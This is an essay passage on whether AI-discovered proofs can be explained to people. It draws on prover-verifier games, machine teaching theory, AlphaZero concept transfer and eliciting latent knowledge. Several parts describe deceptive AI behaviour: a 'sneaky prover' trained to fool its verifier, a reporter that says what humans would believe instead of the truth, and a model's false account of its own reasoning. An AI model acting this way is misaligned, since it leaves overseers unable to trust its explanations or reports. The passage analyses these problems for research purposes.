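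The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Most of the detailed results come from a verifier whose initial training used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. The researchers could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure.

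The paper also reports that people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training progressed. This result came from a pilot with only ten people. They saw the solutions over about a month, starting with those from earlier rounds, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check. The prover never trained against human judges, so the small model seems to have served as a rough stand-in for a human listener. That may have worked because both models had learned from mathematics written by people. But the problems were school arithmetic, which is much simpler than a research proof. The human judges also only had to say whether a solution was correct, and nobody tested whether they could then solve a similar problem.

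In a successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the legibility tax by first training a solver only to be correct, then training a separate translator to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The solver can reason in whatever way works best because it does not have to make its own solutions easy to check.

### How much a listener has to share with the prover

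The argument's second step holds for conviction as well as certification. In the graph and colouring tests, the verifier only has to follow a few rules and make random choices, so the prover can convince her without translating its reasoning or knowing what she finds natural. The three extra requirements in steps 3 to 5 are therefore not general requirements for justifying a theorem. Convincing someone by informal argument requires more shared understanding, because a human judge has to understand the statements in a debate and how they bear on the claim. Even so, she can follow a single line of argument down to 91 = 7 × 13 and know that Alice's count is wrong without learning how Bob counts primes.

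## Why explaining takes more than proving: ability and a model of the listener

If the judge wanted to learn how Bob counts primes, Bob would have to explain it to her. Step 3 of the argument is that explaining a proof takes ability beyond what finding it took, and step 4 is that it also takes a model of the listener. Step 4 is easier to test, because computer scientists have a mathematical theory of teaching that shows exactly how the shortest lesson changes with the learner.

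### Teaching a cut-off

Suppose a machine accepts whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 if they are at or above some cut-off, and rejects the rest. A learner knows this but doesn't know that the cut-off is 400. If she can choose which numbers to try, her best method is to halve the possibilities each time. She tries 500, which the machine accepts, then 250, which it rejects, and so on. Ten tries are enough to find the cut-off, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

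A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples: the machine rejects 399 and accepts 400. Most of the information comes from the teacher's choice of numbers rather than from the two yes-or-no answers. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this example with a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1. A learner needs roughly 1,000 random examples or ten questions of her own to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. A good teacher can show it to her with two examples, whatever the precision required.

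Now suppose the learner thinks the machine might also have an upper limit, so that it could accept only the numbers from 400 to 700. From the same two examples, she can work out where the accepted numbers start but not where they end, which leaves 601 possibilities. The teacher has to add that the machine accepts 1,000. Neither the machine nor the teacher's knowledge of it has changed, but a teacher with the first learner in mind would stop one example too soon and have no reason to suspect the mistake.

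Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this into a general measure. Let C be the set of rules that the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a rule c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The *teaching dimension* of C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

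It is 2 for cut-offs and 4 for intervals, because an interval such as 400 to 700 has two ends, and each end needs an accepted number and a rejected number.

Goldman and Kearns require the lesson to work for every learner who settles on a rule that fits the examples. This stops the teacher and learner from cheating with a private code, such as showing the number 17 to mean "rule 17". The teacher therefore has to know which rules the learner considers possible, but not how she thinks.

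Even that small amount of knowledge can greatly reduce how much the teacher has to show. If the learner believes that the machine accepts exactly one number, the teacher can show her that number and stop. But if she thinks it accepts either one number or none, and it in fact accepts none, the teacher has to show her all 1,000 rejections, since any number left out might be the one it accepts. Goldman and Kearns proved that the teaching dimension of a set of rules is at most the number of rules minus one, and that whenever a set reaches that maximum, removing one particular rule lowers its teaching dimension to 1. So it can be worth finding out whether a listener takes one particular possibility seriously.

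### When a true example misleads

Learners can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Zhu and colleagues consider a student who has to learn the slope θ of a line y = θx. Suppose the true slope is 2. A student who fits the data exactly can learn this from the single point (1, 2). A more cautious student keeps his estimates small in order not to overreact to a few data points. He chooses the θ that minimises

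(y − θx)² + λθ²

where λ measures his caution. With one example, his answer is θ = xy/(x² + λ). If λ is 1, the point (1, 2) leads him to a slope of 1.

To teach him the right slope with x = 1, the teacher would have to show him the point (1, 4), which is not on the line. Zhu and colleagues remark that this sort of lying may raise ethical questions in education. An honest teacher who knows about the learner's caution can do almost as well with a more extreme example. The point (10, 20) is on the line, and from it the learner infers a slope of 200/101, or about 1.98.

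A teacher who does not know λ can find out by asking a question. If the student has seen (1, 2) and predicts that y will be 1 when x is 1, then λ must be 1. Real students answer less consistently, so the teacher may need several questions.

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) reports that a good estimate of the learning rate, which is how far each example moves the learner, matters much more to a teacher than a good estimate of what the learner knew at the start. The result is about learning algorithms and may not hold for mathematicians, but it suggests that a list of the theorems a reader knows would be a poor listener model on its own.

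Explaining a proof differs from labelling examples because the reader has to see the reasons as well as reach the right answer. If anything, this makes the listener more important. In McKay's proof, for example, some readers need a reason for rotating the sequences, while a specialist may have seen the trick many times and need none.

### How much ability a lesson takes

In this theory the teacher already knows the rule, so any further ability he needs is for choosing the lesson. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest lesson is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each example rules out some of the wrong rules, and the teacher has to rule out all of them with as few examples as possible.

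Suppose there are six wrong rules and three available examples:

- Example A rules out rules 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Example B rules out rules 1, 3 and 5.
- Example C rules out rules 2, 4 and 6.

A teacher who starts with the most powerful example picks A and then needs both B and C, even though B and C alone would have been enough. This is easy to see with six rules, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest lesson when there are thousands. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) describes a natural set of rules for which the teacher's computation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It also shows that some rules with short formulas can be taught only with exponentially many examples.

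So it can be harder to find the best lesson than to find the rule. A passable lesson is much easier to find, because the teacher can take each wrong rule in turn and give an example that excludes it. Choosing the example that excludes the most remaining wrong rules each time usually does better. Computer scientists have proved that the resulting lesson is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows like the logarithm of the number of rules. In this setting, the extra ability mainly makes the lesson shorter. That matters a lot to readers with limited time, and it might have helped Thurston's readers, who spent three weeks on one section of his notes.

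Ordinary teaching similarly suggests that explaining a proof takes a different ability from finding one, and not necessarily more of the same ability. Lecturers regularly explain theorems they could never have been the first to prove, while some outstanding mathematicians explain their own work badly.

Step 3 is more convincing when an explanation requires a new proof. If a program's proof has no plan that a person could reconstruct, the explainer has to find a proof that has one, which may be harder than finding the original. The explainer already knows the theorem is true and can borrow lemmas from the existing proof, but a prover that barely found one proof may be unable to find another. By contrast, McKay's proof needed only the case p = 2, which takes less ability than the theorem itself. The surplus ability an explainer needs depends on the proof, so step 3 is too strong as a general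 rule.

### The curse of knowledge

Greater knowledge can even make someone worse at predicting what others will understand. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called this the *curse of knowledge*. They asked one group to forecast companies' earnings from past data. A second group saw the same data and the actual earnings, and had to guess the first group's forecasts. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, although they had money at stake and would have done better to ignore what they knew. When people traded on their guesses in an experimental market, the bias shrank by about half.

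In her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would recognise the song. The tappers predicted about 50%, but the listeners recognised only 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%.

The tappers knew that tapping removes the melody and leaves listeners with very little to identify a song by. But they could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, and apparently could not imagine the taps without it. Practice at tapping or a deeper knowledge of music would not have corrected their estimate, but asking the listener to name a few songs would have done so almost immediately.

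These experiments tested people, and a program may not have the same bias. A program that learned only from a proof checker may have a worse problem, because it has never had any evidence of what people find obvious, whereas a human tapper has at least been a listener. A language model has plenty of indirect evidence, since what authors leave out shows what they expect of their readers. The human results show that knowing a subject is separate from knowing a listener, and that the first can improve while the second gets worse.

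### Searching for common ground

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) that explanation can fail even if nobody is biased, dishonest or unwilling. In one of their examples, an engineer tries to explain to a doctor a medical program that combines the verdicts of many simple decision procedures (a "random forest"). The doctor's habit of seeking second opinions gives them the common ground they need, but the engineer may not think of it before the consultation ends.

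Truong and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model. The explainer knows N concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares K of the others with the listener. The explainer tries one concept at a time as a starting point. If the listener knows it, the explainer can build a chain from there to the new idea, and both of them benefit. If not, they have wasted time and can try again or give up. Every concept is connected to every other, so a wrong start never leads to a dead end.

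The expected number of tries is

N / (K + 1)

An explainer who knows 100 concepts and shares 9 of them with the listener needs ten tries on average, while one who knows 1,000 and shares the same 9 needs 100. Truong and colleagues therefore conclude that more knowledgeable explainers may gain less from starting.

The two parties don't know K. Suppose they start by treating every possible value as equally likely. The first try then has a 1/2 chance of success. Each failure suggests that they have less in common than they thought, so the chances for the following tries are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. If success is worth six times the effort of a try, the fifth try, with a 1/6 chance, is no longer worth making, so they will stop after four failures. If they share a fifth of the explainer's concepts, this will happen about 40% of the time, even though neither has done anything wrong.

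An explainer who is confident that common ground exists will persist for longer. If they are sure that ten of 300 concepts are shared, each failure narrows the search, so the next try looks slightly more promising.

The conclusion about knowledgeable explainers depends on holding the overlap fixed. If the explainer with 1,000 concepts shares 99 of them, the average is back to ten tries. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share many concepts with their users. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately even from AlphaZero's network, which learned chess without seeing any human games. But the overlap may be smaller in the parts that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting human concepts with up to 85% accuracy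 in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

The explainer in this model also has to search without knowing which concepts to try first, although it has an estimate of how much the listener knows. With a listener model, the engineer would know to begin with second opinions. So the calculation is better evidence for step 4 than for the claim that explanation must often fail. A program with a good listener model could also do most of the search before taking up any of the listener's time.

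In another respect, the model makes explanation too easy. Truong and colleagues assume that the listener accepts any chain from a familiar concept to the new one, however long. By that standard, a 17-million-line formal proof would explain its theorem to anyone who knew Lean's axioms.

Truong and colleagues think that when explanation fails, people have to choose between rejecting a result and trusting whoever produced it. They also point out that someone who accepts knowledge on trust cannot apply, adapt or pass it on independently. A proof checker gives mathematicians a third option, but someone who accepts a theorem because Lean verified its proof has the same limitation.

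### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a good test of whether an explainer needs a model of its listener, because it has no such model and produces moves without explaining them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried to teach some of its ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

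The researchers first had to find ideas worth teaching. They looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in its training. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and chooses the one it rates highest. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along that line of play with its activity along inferior lines. They looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger along the preferred line at every step and involved as few of the network's units as possible. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept and used other positions in which it distinguished good play from bad as examples.

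Most candidates were useless for teaching. To filter them, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student:

1. For each concept, they chose the most recent version that agreed with the final AlphaZero's best move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. It could play chess but did not yet know the concept.
2. They trained this student on some of the examples.
3. They tested it on examples it had not seen, and compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

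This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether each remaining pattern was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, as one would expect of an idea that people had not used. That check removed 27.1% of the remaining patterns.

The grandmasters went through a similar process. Each of them tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tackled new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. All four did better the second time:

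| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one position, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which seems to waste a move, draws Black's pawn forward and leaves a gap in front of the king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they had not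 thought of combining them in this way. The grandmaster described another plan from the same concept as "not natural".

Four players are too few to settle much, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. All four followed the same procedure, so the study had no comparison group that spent the same time on ordinary puzzles. The new positions may also have been easier, or the first round may have taught the players to look for stranger moves. The researchers think champions are less prone to this second effect than weaker players, because champions look for surprising moves anyway. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable in chess, where the program is far stronger than any human.

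The study separates two versions of step 4. People could learn from AlphaZero even though it had no listener model, but the researchers had to take account of their listeners. The student program represented someone who understands chess but lacks the idea, and the collection of human games represented what people already know. The researchers chose champions because they suspected that only players at the frontier of human knowledge could learn such ideas from examples alone, and they expected other players to need different teaching. So some listener model is necessary, but the people who design the lesson can supply it.

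It is less clear how much the grandmasters understood. They got better at finding the moves, which is one of the abilities that make up understanding on Avigad's account. The researchers tried to describe the concepts in words but admitted that their descriptions might miss some of the depth. Mathematicians would want a verbal description as well as the ability, because they need to state a lemma before they can use it elsewhere.

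### A model that asks about its user

The grandmasters could not question AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against it to see why those moves fail. Been Kim, one of those researchers, has since proposed going much further with language models. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a model help people understand it through conversation, taking the initiative and adjusting to what each person knows. They call this *agentic interpretability* and contrast it with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a network's internal activity from outside.

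They argue that a system needs a model of the listener because, if it knew nothing about its user, it would have to guess what she needed. It might still manage to explain a simple idea, by luck or by covering every possibility at great length, but this would be hopeless for a complicated one. The listener model can be as simple as the earlier part of the conversation, in which the user mentioned that she had never studied some topic, or it can be an explicit record of what she understands and what she has confused.

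Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and set puzzles to match. In mathematics, one question can be enough to choose an explanation. To explain why the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares, a system could ask whether the reader has met complex numbers, then choose between the proof using Gaussian integers and the one using school algebra.

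The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples, so it offers no evidence that the method works. The method also depends on the model being honest, and Kim and colleagues recommend inspective methods where deception could be dangerous. Even an honest model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers often can't state the rules of their own grammar. Both problems are less serious for an explanation of a proof, which the reader can check, than for a report of reasoning, which is close to what Kim and colleagues want.

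A model of the listener makes good explanations possible, but it can also help a system mislead. The sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments earned its reward by learning which false solutions its verifier would accept. A system rewarded for satisfying readers would have a similar incentive to make them feel that they understood, even when they didn't.

### Whether the finder has to be the explainer

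The chess study supports an obvious objection to this part of the argument, which is that the system that finds a proof shouldn't also have to explain it, just as a composer doesn't have to play the violin. A mathematician could give the proof to a second system or a colleague to explain, as people have already done with AI-written guides to the Riemann hypothesis proof.

The objection succeeds for someone who only wants to understand the theorem. In that case, steps 3 and 4 describe what the prover and the explainer together need.

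If one system writes the proof and another explains it, the explainer has to understand the proof first. The prover may have ideas about why its construction works that it leaves out of the proof, and the explainer would have to recover them. A formal proof helps the explainer more than it helps a human reader. Without access to the prover's reasoning, the explainer can list the lemmas that the main result uses, look for shorter proofs of them, or drop an assumption and see which step fails. It can also propose a simpler argument and have Lean check it within minutes.

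The division between prover and explainer works less well for a mathematician who wants to know how the prover found the proof, since an independent explainer may give a plausible but false history. It also fails if no available explainer can follow the proof, or if the proof depends on concepts that only the prover has. In either case, the prover would be the only candidate to explain it.

### Testing whether an explanation worked

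Readers' impressions that they have understood something are weak evidence that they have, for much the same reason that the tappers' predictions were weak evidence. A better test is to see what readers can do without help. Kim and colleagues suggest asking people to apply a concept to new cases, for example by predicting whether a chess position illustrates it, and comparing their answers with the model's. For proofs, one can ask the reader to reconstruct the argument, adapt it or extend it.

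To test whether a reader can reconstruct McKay's proof, one could take the text away and, a day later, ask for the proof and the reason behind its strange sequences. The reader could list the steps from memory, but to trace the sequences back to the case p = 2, they would need to have recovered the proof's plan, in Hamami and Morris's sense.

A question about adaptation could ask where the proof uses the fact that p is prime, and what is left of it if the sequences have length 4. Rotating a sequence of length 4 can produce a family of one, two or four members, because a sequence such as a, b, a, b returns to itself after two moves. If s families have two members and t have four, the count becomes

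n³ = r + 2s + 4t

where r is the number of solutions of x⁴ = 1. If n is a multiple of 4, this shows that r is even, but not that it is a multiple of 4. The stronger statement happens to be true, by a theorem of Frobenius, so a reader who looks up the result instead of thinking about the proof will give the wrong answer.

One could test extension by asking the reader to use the same idea to prove that aᵖ − a is a multiple of p whenever p is prime. If beads come in a different colours, there are aᵖ ways to make a row of p beads. Exactly a of these rows have beads of only one colour, and rotation sorts the rest into families of p, so p divides aᵖ − a. For two colours and rows of five, 32 − 2 = 30, or six families of five. This problem doesn't involve groups or products equal to 1, so a reader who sees the connection has learned something from McKay's proof that she can use elsewhere.

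A strong reader might have managed without the explanation, so good answers would not show that the explanation was responsible. A fair experiment would test readers beforehand, as Schut and colleagues did, and then compare groups that spend equal time on different materials. One group might get the proof alone, another the proof with the explanation, and another a conversation with the system. The explanation must not include the test problems, and readers must not have access to the system during the test.

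Such experiments are hard to run, particularly for research mathematics, where only a few dozen people may have the background for a given proof. Kim and colleagues propose using language models as stand-ins for human readers while a method is still in development. The stand-in must not have already learned the idea being explained, or it will solve the test problems regardless of the explanation. Schut and colleagues were able to use an earlier version of AlphaZero that demonstrably chose different moves. A language model trained on most of published mathematics is much less suitable, because it may have already learned the proof.

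## Translating machine reasoning into human concepts

An explainer may know exactly what its listener knows and still be unable to explain a proof to her, because its reasoning uses ideas she lacks. Step 5 of the argument is that explaining a proof requires a way to translate such ideas into the listener's concepts. An unfamiliar concept sometimes turns out to be a familiar one under another description. If it doesn't, the translator can define it in terms the listener knows, and if the definition means nothing to her, the translator has to teach her how to use the concept.

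### Fifteen, two squares and compactness

Two players take turns picking different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose a program plays this game perfectly and reports that it opened with 5 because 5 belongs to four winning triples. Now arrange the numbers like this:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Suppose a program plays a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The program chooses 5. If the numbers are arranged in a grid with rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. So the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, and the program took the centre square. Once someone has spotted the match between numbers and squares, every strategy can be translated from one game to the other without loss.

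Other concepts have no familiar equivalent, but the translator can build them from known parts. For example, a program might keep sorting whole numbers by a strange test. A number passes if every prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 appears an even number of times (possibly zero) in its factorisation. So 45 = 3² × 5 passes and 21 = 3 × 7 fails. A reader can apply this test without seeing its point. By a classical theorem, the numbers that pass are exactly the sums of two squares, if 0 counts as a square. For instance, 45 = 6² + 3².

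The translator now has two definitions to choose from, and the program's is sometimes better. For example, the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. Proving this from the familiar definition takes an algebraic identity or the Gaussian integers. With the program's test, the proof takes one line, because the product contains each prime as often as the two factors do together, and the sum of two even numbers is even. If the translator replaced the program's definition with the familiar one, a reader who accepts that the two agree would lose a good explanation.

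Sometimes the listener needs a new concept. In *The Second Machine Turn*, Asvin G. (2025) gives compactness as an example of an idea that a network might use without naming it. Suppose a student knows that a function on finitely many points has a largest value, and asks why a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, can't grow without limit.

1. Around each point there is an open interval on which the function stays within 1 of its value at that point.
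2. Finitely many of these intervals are enough to cover everything from 0 to 1.
3. The function is bounded on each of them, and the largest of finitely many bounds works everywhere.

The second step uses compactness, which means that whenever open intervals cover the set, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. This fails without the endpoint 0, and 1/x grows without limit on the set that remains. The student already knew every word in the definition, but the definition alone would not have told her that compactness lets an infinite set behave like a finite one. She learns that from proofs like this one and from cases like 1/x.

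Asvin G. argues that until someone explicitly states a concept that a network has learned, it can't be used outside the contexts where the network learned it. He compares this with algebraic geometry, where the Italian school had brilliant intuitions but lacked the precise language that Alexander Grothendieck later supplied.

Every definition in Lean unfolds into earlier definitions, so every concept in a formal proof can be built from known parts. The proof's translator has the harder job of identifying which of the thousands of intermediate definitions are worth teaching.

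### The diamond and the camera

A translator can also be wrong without its listeners noticing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge each one by the predicted video. A sequence that lets a thief tamper with the camera could look as good as one that protects the diamond. But to predict the misleading video, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera.

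An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the correct answers in simple cases, where they can tell what happened. But two very different reporters would match those answers perfectly. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the video.

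| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after faking the picture perfectly | Gone | Safe | No reliable answer |

Training changes the reporter only when its answers differ from the ones people gave. Both reporters get the same score, so the data provide no reason to prefer either. If people mislabel some cases, the data favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

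Christiano and colleagues try to improve the training data. A person could operate the vault herself using a subtle trick she invented, then label the result correctly even though the trick would fool anyone else watching. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who considers every trick a person could invent. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but turning the predictor's knowledge into human science could take far more computation than training the predictor. People might instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so they would still have to translate it into human concepts.

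Another approach is to penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have, such as complexity. Simulating a person's whole view of the world seems more complicated than looking up one fact, so this penalty ought to favour the direct translator. But as the predictor grows, translation may keep getting more complicated while simulating a person does not, until simulation becomes the simpler option.

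One could also penalise a reporter for relying on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. This fails if a thief hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. The predictor can then compute that people won't believe there was a theft before it computes whether there will be one. Because the penalty favours early answers, the reporter will answer "safe".

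These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues drop a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, so they do not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. But the underlying problem applies to any explainer that people train on their own approval. When mathematicians already understand a proof, a true account of its key idea may well match the account they expect, but the two can differ when nobody understands the proof yet.

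### What a proof checker adds

In mathematics, unlike in the vault example, there is a way to label cases that would fool people. Suppose a translator writes a step that reads well but is false. A mathematician might approve it, but nobody could prove it in Lean, and a strong prover might prove its negation. Training on such results would penalise the translator for a false claim even when every human reader found it convincing.

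Such checks used to take years. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recalls that Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and that AI then did the work in 11 days. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that Axiom's programs turned about 7,654 pages of a reference work on algebraic geometry into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. Asking for a readable version of a machine's proof and formalising that version from scratch is therefore becoming practical. If the translator has introduced a false step, the formalisation will fail at that step. This works only if the formaliser has to follow the written steps, because otherwise it may prove the theorem another way, as the Navier–Stokes mismatches showed.

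Remarks about why a proof works are harder to check than the proof itself. For example, n³ − n is always a multiple of 6 because it equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), and among three consecutive whole numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. If a translator adds a comment to the Lean proof wrongly saying that the result holds because the coefficients, 1 and −1, add up to zero, the proof still compiles because Lean ignores comments.

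One can test this remark by applying it to another polynomial. The coefficients of n³ + n − 2 also add up to zero, but for n = 2 the expression equals 8, which is not a multiple of 6. Mathematicians can similarly test a claim that an assumption is essential by looking for a counterexample when the assumption is dropped. But many remarks, such as calling a construction "the natural one to try", are too vague to test this way.

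Formalising a proof provides no evidence for claims about how the system found it, because those are not mathematical claims. After the Riemann hypothesis announcement, Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* predicted that many mathematicians would want to know how the AI had reached its conclusion. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that asking the model won't reveal this, because a model explaining its own answer predicts more text without access to the computation that produced the answer. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" and thinks it can help users evaluate the answer, but not learn where it came from.

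Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 fits Sarkar's argument, but the soccer and rugby experiment shows that he overstates it, since models can report some of their internal states. Checking whether a particular report is accurate requires independent evidence, such as saved working or measurements inside the network. Nobody has a set of correct answers about a strong prover's choices on hard problems with which to train a reporter, so the problem of the diamond remains.

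### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if capable reasoners tended to form the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the idea that they do the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. He starts by observing that most details of a physical system have no effect far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can predict how it will push on a piston from little more than its pressure, volume and temperature, because collisions scramble everything else. Any system that learns to predict the world efficiently should therefore discover temperature, whether or not it resembles a human.

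The argument is weaker for mathematics, where no noise wipes out the details. Which details matter depends on the question. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, but its number of digits depends on how large the factors are. Reasoners that pursue different questions might therefore keep different summaries. But some structures are useful for many questions. Groups appear in the study of equations, crystals and knots, so a prover that worked in all of these areas would have good reason to discover them.

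Neural networks offer some evidence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained in different ways on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of reality. In one test, they took captioned pictures and found the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly to each one. They then found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many of the ten matched. More capable language models agreed better with the image models. But the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten matched, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

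Later tests have had mixed results. In 2025, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris built a program that translates between the numerical codes that different language models assign to passages of text. It learned to do this without seeing any passage in both codes, which would be very difficult unless the codes had a similar structure. But in 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić reported that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent similarity in overall structure disappeared, although models still tended to place the same items close together.

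None of this shows that a machine would arrive at human mathematics by itself. The text models all learned from human writing, and the captions described the same scenes as the pictures. Sarnak's test would be much better evidence, because the prover would start without human theories.

Machine and human concepts might also stop agreeing at some level of ability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports a conjecture by Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. He suggested that the simplest models are easy to understand, but that somewhat larger ones are confusing because they can't represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve, their concepts would become clearer, until at about human level they would start to use concepts that are just as clear but increasingly alien.

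Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's views. As evidence for the rising part of the curve, he mentioned that InceptionV1, a stronger image-recognition network, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. The later fall was a guess about systems that did not exist. Hubinger suspected that it would affect only unaided human readers, and that people working with AI assistants might continue to understand stronger models.

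Evidence from chess partly supports Olah's conjecture. Lomasov and colleagues found fewer recognisable human concepts in their network's deeper layers, which is roughly what the conjecture would suggest, but they compared layers of one network, not networks of different strengths. Grandmasters also learned something from AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, so a concept can be alien in Olah's sense and still be teachable. Even if Olah is right, a stronger prover's reasoning might need more translation but still be possible to translate.

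### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's argument

Philosophers have asked whether any one translation between very different minds could be the correct one, and whether translation could fail completely. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past and someone cries "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit". Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argued that the linguist could adjust the rest of the translation to suit any of these choices, producing dictionaries that conflict with each other but fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He held that there would be no fact about which dictionary was right.

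In set theory, mathematicians can define 0 as the empty set and each later number as the set of all the numbers before it, so that 3 is {0, 1, 2}. They can also define each later number as the set containing only the number just before it, so that 3 is {2}. Both definitions give the same theorems of arithmetic, but 1 is a member of 3 only under the first. If an alien reasoner had only ever done arithmetic, a translator couldn't determine from its proofs which sets its numbers were.

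This indeterminacy matters little for explanation, because a mathematician could learn all of the alien's arithmetic from either translation. It matters more for reports of reasoning, where someone might ask which concept the system actually used. According to Quine, that question may have no answer. In the vault example, by contrast, there is a fact about whether the diamond has gone, and the two reporters give different answers about it, but the training data don't include the cases that would tell them apart.

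Donald Davidson argued in 1974 against the idea of a completely untranslatable conceptual scheme. To work out what a speaker means, an interpreter matches the speaker's words with the circumstances in which they are spoken, and has to assume that the speaker is right about most things. If this method failed entirely, the interpreter would have no grounds for thinking that the speaker's sounds expressed beliefs or were a language.

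A machine's formal proof cannot be completely untranslatable, because people share the rules by which they recognise it as a proof, and they understand the statement it proves. But Davidson's argument does not limit how long a translation might be or how much ability a reader might need to follow it. People can look up every term in a formal proof, and the proof may still explain nothing to them.

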